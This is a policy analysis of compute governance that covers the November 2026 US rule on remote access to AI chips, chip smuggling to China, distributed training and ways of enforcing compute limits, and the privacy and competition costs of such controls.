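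In late November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them US-controlled goods, but the listing does not by itself remove any chips they already have.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning that it applies while the public can still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027. According to the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

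The main provision restricts the use of chips in foreign data centers worldwide. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable. As calculated earlier, reaching the threshold takes 758 H100s, in one data center or across linked ones. BIS considers applications case by case.

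To show that it lacks such knowledge, the seller has to obtain the data center's records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale. This gives data center operators a good reason to name their customers, because they will otherwise struggle to buy chips.

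The threshold also includes some computing that no Chinese company uses directly. The rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This would cover the contractor who receives data from China and sends back weights. This provision is one of the hardest to enforce, since the contractor's ownership doesn't show its link to the Chinese client and their contract may be confidential.

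#### Chips already installed

Export controls usually apply when goods change hands or cross a border. Under the new rule, a data center can also need authorization for chips it already owns if it starts providing restricted access above the threshold, because BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that sites run by American companies abroad are not exempt.

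Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement applies to operators providing a "significant volume" of computing power, and those who miss the deadline face future export restrictions. BIS did not define "significant volume", but the law firm thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts.

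#### Five countries and one exemption

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without this license if the supplier reports every month. The reports include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP (National Law Review, 2026). BIS can therefore keep a running count of what American companies install in the five countries, but the reports do not show what happens to the chips later.

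The worldwide control exempts computing that a data center provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses the next product or video to show a customer. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The exemption spares shops and social-media companies whose software has little to do with frontier AI, but it also means that whether a license is needed depends on which program is running.

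### One data center under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center in Johor with 4,000 H100s and five customers. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it draws about 6 megawatts. In 2025, BIS advised sellers to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

| Customer | H100s rented | Million TPP | Counts toward the 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 1,400 | 22.2 | No |
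| American software company | 1,500 | 23.7 | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer | 500 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Chinese video company, for recommendations only | 400 | 6.3 | No, once BIS has the required report |
| Singaporean startup training a model for a Chinese client | 200 | 3.2 | Yes |

If the rule is read as combining all restricted companies, 700 chips with a total of 11.1 million TPP count toward the threshold. This puts the data center just below it, so its current business does not need a license. If the data center wants to buy 100 more chips, however, the supplier needs a license because the site is in Malaysia and the owner is not American. The supplier also has to ask for the data center's customer records.

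If the video company then starts using its 400 chips to train a model that generates video, the count rises to 1,100 chips and 17.4 million TPP. The operator must now get a license or take back at least 343 chips from the restricted customers, even though nobody has bought, sold or moved a chip. The operator would not need a license if the rule counted each company separately, because the largest restricted customer has only 500 chips.

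The operator may not notice the change. It can see that the chips are drawing more power or exchanging more data, but that could also mean the video company is training a new recommender system, which is still exempt. The operator could require the customer to report any new use and ask for an explanation when power use or data exchange changes. Verifying the answer would require access to the customer's software or a kind of attestation that does not yet work across large numbers of chips.

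An American owner could bring more chips into Malaysia without the country license, but the worldwide control would still apply to its Chinese customers. Neither provision would apply if the same data center were in Texas. As National Law Review explains, chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and the rule covers only foreign data centers. A Chinese company can therefore still rent computing in the United States from a willing American provider, unless another law prevents the deal.

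### The dispute over legal authority

For almost twenty years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat selling cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that a provider of computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," and sees the new rule as a significant exception to that position.

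On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the missing authority, but the Senate has not passed it. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that its officials thought the existing law was insufficient or at least unclear.

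BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. In the rule, it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This reply is strongest when an American supplier sells new chips to a data center knowing how they will be used, because export law has long restricted sales for particular uses. It is weaker when a Malaysian company already owns the chips and changes its customers, because the company is providing only a new service.

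BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 rule as having always required sellers to get a license if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. It has told companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls this retroactive. The new interpretation is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2025 description of training for Chinese customers as a warning sign of certain military uses, since it would have been odd to describe something already forbidden that way.

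The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Officials who doubted the need for the rule may be less eager to enforce it, though its authorship does not make it unlawful.

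A court may not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, excludes most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency's rules, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A foreign data center would also gain little by winning such a case if its suppliers decided that selling to it was too risky.

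The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress time to review licenses for advanced chip sales to China and similar countries, and a procedure for blocking them, similar to the process for large arms sales. The bill deals mainly with direct sales, such as those under the H200 licenses, so it would do little about renting computing power in Malaysia.

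The annual defense bill is one possible route for such measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Lawmakers were still negotiating the chip provisions on December 1. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

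### Why Chinese chips weaken the rule

The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, must follow US rules when it makes advanced chips for certain customers. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export law. But BIS has few ways to punish a company in China that uses a Chinese chip and buys nothing from American suppliers.

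Estimates of Chinese production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, though shortages of high-bandwidth memory or low factory yields could have reduced output.

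A 910C performs roughly 780 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 12,500 TPP. About 960 of them would reach the export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

| Chips made in a year | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Clusters of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.5 billion | about 158,000 | about 208 |
| 600,000 | 7.5 billion | about 474,000 | about 625 |

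At either level, China can supply a great many developers with a cluster the size of the threshold, so the rule cannot keep them from getting one. It may raise their costs, because Ascend chips use more power for the same work and developers have to adapt their software, as the GLM-5 team did.

Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 127,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than a fifth of the output Huawei planned for 2026. A December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total production in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. While that gap lasts, export controls can limit how many frontier training runs Chinese companies attempt at once, even if they cannot prevent any particular run.

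The November rule is also meant to limit Chinese designs made in foreign factories. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Sophgo after a chip that matched Sophgo's order was found in a Huawei processor. Factories and packaging firms now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized. The broad wording also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

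Chinese chips also give other governments an alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Those chips would have provided about 37 million TPP, three times the threshold, outside the US licensing system. If Huawei eventually has chips to spare, a country that finds US conditions too strict can buy from China instead.

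### Agreements among chip-making countries

The United States can use rewards and penalties to get other governments to cooperate. The AI Diffusion Rule offered larger allocations in return for security commitments, and the December 2024 controls exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The November 2026 rule relies more on penalties. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or Entity List designations.

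Penalties can produce quick results in a country that depends on American chips. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia announced its plan to make data centers disclose their imported chips. But penalties give officials little reason to do more than Washington asks, and Malaysia later limited the requirement to chips under US export controls.

An agreement would work better if the main chip-making countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could enforce it under their own laws. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, a former US export-control official argues that allies need wider legal powers to control uses, users and services, and more resources to administer them. They also have to believe that the controls serve their own security. A government that has never treated computing as a security matter may have no law that lets it stop a local company from renting out chips.

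Shared thresholds would also help governments find customers who split their chip rentals among unconnected providers in several countries. If the governments used the same unit, identified customers in the same way and exchanged their totals, they could add up all the chips a customer rents. They would have to decide how much commercial information to share, since the totals would reveal companies' plans to foreign officials and possibly to competitors.

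### Treaties and talks with China

Agreements among American allies leave out China, the country that the controls are mainly meant to restrict. A treaty that included China would have to bind both sides. The 2025 draft treaty described earlier would require governments on both sides to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The low threshold of 16 H100s would make inspection a huge task. A million H100s could form up to 62,500 clusters of 16, but only about 1,300 clusters of 758. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to check with a threshold of 758, but a country could keep many smaller clusters outside the system.

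The closest precedent is the inspection of civilian nuclear material. Countries declare what they have, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks it by weighing material, taking samples and sealing containers. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way. Verifying what the chips are used for is harder, because a cluster can switch from weather forecasting to training a language model in minutes and leave no physical trace. Inspectors would need cameras, tamper-proof meters or access to the software, and both governments would worry that the equipment could be used to steal trade secrets or military data.

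People also disagree about whether a treaty would be fair. Freezing computing at present levels would preserve the United States' lead, and Chinese officials could reasonably object to that. Americans could reasonably object to equal limits, because American companies would have to shut down more chips than Chinese companies would. Export controls make the problem harder, since China has less reason to accept limits on chips from a government that is already trying to keep it from getting them.

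Official talks have been much less ambitious. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Such a channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not require either of them to declare a cluster.

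A first agreement could cover only very large clusters. The American reporting threshold of 2023 was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 150 megawatts. Each government could check the other's declarations of sites that size against satellite images before either had to admit foreign inspectors.

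## When computing is hidden

Registration rules, power limits and export controls give some owners a reason to hide their chips. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest historical test of how much computing can continue in hiding.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

A worldwide network of computers maintains the records of Bitcoin, a digital currency. Miners' computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the miner who finds an answer adds the next batch of records and receives new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses.

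China's share of the world's hashrate fell from as much as 75 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* also reports that the share was falling before the government acted. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021 and banned mining in June. Researchers at Cambridge recorded almost no mining in China in July and August, but the reported share jumped to 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022. The table gives each country's share of world hashrate from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

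| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | about 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Much of the mining that left China went to the United States, whose share had been under 11 percent in January 2021, and to Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan then had power shortages, raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. The world's hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021, but recovered to 194 by late December and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

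About four years after the ban, the trade site Bitcoin News reported that the mining company Luxor estimated China's share of world hashrate at 14 percent, behind only the United States and Russia. That was 145 exahashes per second, more than three times China's level in January 2022. Newer machines make more guesses per second, so the number of machines may have grown by much less.

The Cambridge figures come from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. The pools infer miners' locations from their internet connections, but a miner can make a connection appear to come from another country. Cambridge's data show 3 percent of world mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, but the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. They also doubt that miners could have secretly built a fifth of the world's capacity within a month.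 Many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but hid their location for the first two months and then became less cautious.

The total hashrate is a useful check because it does not depend on where miners claim to be. At its lowest point in June, it was about 70 percent below its December level. China's 46 percent share cannot explain all of that fall, and a single day's figure is noisy, but a fall that large means many machines did stop. The ban therefore seems to have closed more than half of China's mining or driven it abroad, while a large remainder continued illegally.

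### Why training is harder to scatter than mining

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently. A miner can put ten of them in each of a hundred buildings and lose almost no output, because each machine only has to receive a small amount of data and report an answer when it finds one. If the police seize one building, the machines in the other 99 keep running.

Ordinary AI training does not divide this way. *Agora* (2026) describes how chips train a large model in synchronized steps. Every copy of the model starts a step with identical weights, the chips exchange the corrections they have calculated, and all copies apply the same update before the next step begins.

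The corrections for a model the size of GLM-5, at two bytes for each of its 744 billion weights, come to about 1.5 terabytes. Sending them once over a household connection of 100 megabits per second would take:

(1.5 × 10¹²) × 8 ÷ (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 120,000 seconds, or 33 hours

A training run has many thousands of steps, so a developer who scattered the chips without changing anything else could not finish in a practical amount of time. Data centers use links thousands of times faster than those between scattered chips, and divide the traffic among many of them.

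Running a finished model is much more like mining than training one is, because servers that each hold a complete copy don't need to be linked. So the mining ban is a better guide to how much inference could continue in hiding than to how much training could.

AI developers also have a harder time getting hardware than Chinese miners did. Chinese companies made most of the world's mining machines, but a developer who wants the best AI chips usually needs Nvidia's, and in many countries has to get them past export controls.

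### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

The largest American prosecution concerns servers made by the California company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

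The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. The charges against the other two remain unproven, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

On October 1, 2026, the FBI's investigation of another case led to the arrest of a California businessman, Greg Lui. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through other countries (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). A month earlier, prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). By mid-November, the United States had charged 17 people in six investigations, according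 to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

Prosecutions cover only what investigators have found and can describe in court, and they include chips that may never have arrived. Estimating the total therefore requires a model.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

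Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two calculations and has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100 equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted from legal buyers. The researchers reduce this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then increase it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption is that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the total, a figure they chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000.

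The second calculation starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. The two calculations start from different evidence, but they are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

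Undetected smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. If outsiders have detected 80 percent of the smuggled chips, the true total is 1.25 times the known amount, but if they have detected 10 percent, it is ten times the known amount. Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation, also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turn out to be in a warehouse outside China, the result of the first calculation will fall considerably.

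Later evidence mostly points to large totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that The Information alleged one network had moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion, and that Reuters could not verify this. Some of those chips are probably already in Epoch AI's total.

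### How large the smuggled stock is

The central estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's. That is enough for six clusters of the size that American companies had to report under the 2023 executive order, or about 870 clusters at the threshold in the November 2026 export rule.

However, the chips did not all go to one buyer. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A developer who wanted 100,000 chips for one training run would have to collect them from many sellers or control one of the few very large schemes.

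Legal supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped AI chips for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is three times the central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If those sales go ahead, licensing decisions could affect China's supply more than smuggling does.

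Buyers pay more for smuggled hardware, but the higher price has not stopped them from buying it. Smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia told the Associated Press that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026)).

These figures are not evidence that large clusters can be hidden from the government of the country they are in. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so a buyer there has to deceive American officials but can install the chips openly. A developer hiding from its own government would also have to conceal the building, the power supply and the staff.

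### Training across several sites

Researchers have developed ways to train one model on chips in different places without exchanging corrections at every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data for a number of steps. The sites then send each other a summary of how their weights have changed, average the changes and begin the next round from the same weights. They can compress the summaries to reduce the traffic further.

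Splitting training across sites makes it less efficient. The copies of the model at different sites diverge between exchanges, and averaging their conflicting updates wastes some of the computation. The loss grows with the number of sites. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so a developer may have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

The largest published run of this kind as of May 2026 produced a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. There were about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, according to Clark, in *ImportAI 449*. They worked openly and published the weights. By the standard formula, the run used:

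6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The run used about a fourteenth of the computing estimated for GLM-5 and a twenty-first of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The 160 chips would have fitted in one room. The run therefore shows that separately owned chips can train a model together, but not that anyone can do so on the scale of a frontier cluster.

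The gap between decentralized training runs and the frontier is much larger. In January 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported an Epoch AI estimate that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*). These runs have been growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate they would reach Grok 4's size in a little over two years, if developers could find enough chips. Epoch AI considers decentralized training at the frontier technically feasible but thinks developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

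Large companies may use the same methods for a different reason. Perhaps no single place will have enough electricity for the biggest future runs, so a company could link several data centers. One proposal would join 23 sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. The sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, so officials could easily find them all.

A developer trying to avoid regulation would want small sites. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while keeping each site below the size at which it must register.

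That conclusion depends on a simulation that extrapolates its main estimates from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to continue for up to two years. Rahman has more confidence in the finding that developers could cross the lower thresholds than in the results above 10²⁶ FLOP. At that level, the simulated model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the computation.

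Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to developing superintelligence. Much of the paper is about how to enforce an agreement to halt.

### Countermeasures

The table gives Rahman's ratings of six countermeasures. They are judgments, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
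|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

#### Chip tracking

A registry works especially well against distributed training because scattered chips are less efficient, so a developer needs more of them. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as one in a single cluster. If officials can account for most of the chips in a country, the developer will have trouble finding the extra ones.

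The registry's main gap is chips sold before it began. Their owners may never register them, and a distributed run can combine old chips with new ones. This gap will shrink as the old chips wear out or become too slow to justify the electricity they use.

#### Whistleblowing

A project with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one report is 18 percent. With 300, it is:

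1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The calculation is too optimistic if most of the staff don't know what the equipment is for, or if they share the project's aims. Rewards could make each person more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorized training runs. Rewards would do less against a state's own project, whose staff may have no safe way to contact a foreign government.

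#### Forensic accounting

Investigators can also trace payments. The people running a hidden project have to pay for chips, buildings and staff, and their suppliers have their own records. In the Megaspeed investigation, US officials asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales before they inspected Megaspeed's premises.

Trade statistics can reveal signs of smuggling across many companies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Customs agencies sometimes classify or value the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove a crime, but it gives officials a reason to examine particular shipments. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12 million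 that the sender had allegedly declared as electronic components.

#### Thresholds on memory

Rules usually define a large cluster by its speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman recommends that the draft treaty, which covers clusters with the speed of more than 16 H100s, also cover any cluster with more than their combined memory:

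16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes

Ten H200s would exceed this, although they count as only ten H100s by speed. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵-FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Using more sites would create more purchases to trace and involve more people who might reveal the run.

The same idea would make the US export rule stricter. Its threshold of 758 H100s corresponds to about 61 terabytes of memory, which 431 H200s would exceed. The stricter rule would also affect customers who need the memory to serve a large open-weight model and don't intend to train one.

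#### Inspections

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Finding one site of a distributed computing project could lead inspectors to others. But the remaining sites might be able to continue the project, so officials would need to inspect several at once.

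In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replicas with false labels to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a US government inspection. An inspector who picked serial numbers at random could have found a matching label on every box. A useful inspection must therefore make the chip respond, for example by signing a message with its built-in secret key.

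### What enforcement has to achieve

Officials don't have to find every hidden chip to hold back large training runs. Suppose 758 H100s in a registered data center could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year. A developer who scatters them needs three times as much chip time, and can wait three years or buy three times as many chips. Suppose also that officials have a 5 percent chance of discovering the 758-chip project in any month, and that tripling the number of sites triples their opportunities for discovery.

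| | Registered cluster | Hidden, same number of chips | Hidden, three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 758 | 758 | 2,274 |
| Cost at $30,000 per chip | $23 million | $23 million | $68 million |
| Time needed | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year |
| Chance of discovery each month | None | 5% | 14% |
| Chance of finishing | Close to 100% | 16% | 16% |

The chance of finishing is 0.95³⁶, or about 16 percent, in both hidden cases, so a developer would need about six attempts on average for one success. If officials confiscated the chips each time they discovered a project, the faster method would cost about $430 million per success. Most companies would prefer to comply, even if roughly one hidden project in six escaped detection.

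The result depends heavily on the monthly risk, which nobody has measured. If that risk were 1 percent, as it might be for a project protected by a government, the three-year run would have a 70 percent chance of finishing.

Delay also matters, but only temporarily. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year, one year of progress cancels the threefold penalty. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of improvement and investment, a run longer than about four and a half months would fall behind one that started later with better methods and more chips. A hidden developer who wants a leading model therefore has to use more chips rather than train for longer, which makes the project easier to find.

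Officials also have to discover the project before training ends. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted the company in November 2026. If an investigation of a one-year training run took that long, officials could punish the developer but could not stop the run, and the developer might already have published the weights.

Officials have much less time to discover a cluster when someone uses it to run an existing model. In the earlier example, 93 servers could search a program for a serious flaw in about three hours. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent per month, it is almost zero over three hours, so officials would have to know about the servers before the search began.

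None of this reasoning works for a harm that needs only one server. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous open-weight model and a machine that can run it. Even if officials find 950 of them, the other 50 can each do everything that one copy makes possible. They don't have to train the model, buy hundreds of chips or hire staff who might report them. If the task takes a week and each person has a 5 percent chance of being discovered in a month, officials have about a 1 percent chance of finding a given person in time.

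## Limiting the costs and abuse of compute controls

The controls described so far would give officials a register of large clusters, the names of their customers and several ways to shut the clusters down. A legislature that grants these powers should decide at the same time what officials may not do with them. Sastry and colleagues, who see promise in compute governance, warn that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian rule.

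### Favoring those who already have clusters

Critics say that rules on large clusters favor the companies and countries that already own them. A leading AI company has lawyers to handle license applications, and its data centers keep running if a government stops approving new ones. Customer checks at cloud providers don't affect a company that trains models on its own chips, but a startup has to rent chips, apply for permission and wait. Large companies can also lobby for rules that suit them.

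The November 2026 export rule already treats competitors differently. A Malaysian cloud company needs a license to import advanced chips, but an American company operating next door does not, as long as someone files the required reports. A headline in The Business Times described the curbs as tilting Malaysia's data centers toward "American giants". According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission had earlier accused President Biden's 2023 executive order of "reinforcing American dominance". That complaint fits the 2026 rule better, since the 2023 order mainly required companies to report what they were doing.

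It is too early to measure how much the 2026 rule has changed the market, and American cloud companies were expanding in Malaysia before it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought control over computing was fairly widely distributed, although a few firms dominated the chip supply chain. They saw no sign that cloud providers were using their position for political purposes.

The largest American developers have been willing to cooperate. Bernabei and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for American leadership in creating an international agency to verify computing. They see this as an encouraging sign that companies would comply. But a company that thinks the rules will hurt its smaller competitors more would also be likely to support them.

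A regulator can remove some of the advantage by applying the same duties to owned and rented chips, and by approving operators based on how well they check their customers instead of where they are headquartered. Holland & Knight explains that, for the United Arab Emirates, the November rule exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Such a list is fair only if newcomers can join it. Governments can also give universities and startups computing time at public centers. These measures would do little to offset a moratorium on new data centers.

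### Exposing trade secrets and private data

A register of customers and their chip-hours contains valuable information even if it includes none of the customers' data. If a drug company suddenly rents four times as many chips, a competitor could guess that it has a promising project. Some AI developers tell only a few employees how much compute a model took to train, because rivals could use the number to estimate the cost of copying it. Cloud companies keep the location and capacity of their data centers confidential, partly to protect them from attack. A single government database of all this information would be an attractive target for spies.

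The danger is realistic. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. Her department administers the chip controls.

The November rule also makes private companies share sensitive records with each other, because exporters must keep records of data centers' customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip seller could therefore learn a lot about who rents from the data centers it supplies, and it might have invested in those customers' competitors. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted the arrangement, an independent auditor could examine the records instead and tell the seller only whether the data center had passed.

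Sastry and colleagues reply that officials can limit what they collect. If customer checks apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of computing, they barely affect consumers' privacy. Providers can base the checks on chip-hours, chip types and network connections, which they already record. Better cryptographic tools might eventually let a regulator learn only whether a workload complied with the rules. Arms-control researchers have developed similar "information barriers" for nuclear warheads, which let an inspector confirm that a warhead matches a declaration without seeing its design.

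Bernabei and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system built into chips should gather only limited information, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights. The threshold check reveals only one fact about a project, whereas a snapshot is a copy of the model itself. If a snapshot leaked, the developer could not recall it, just as it could not recall an open-weight release. A regulator that needs to examine weights should therefore do so on the developer's premises, without taking a copy.

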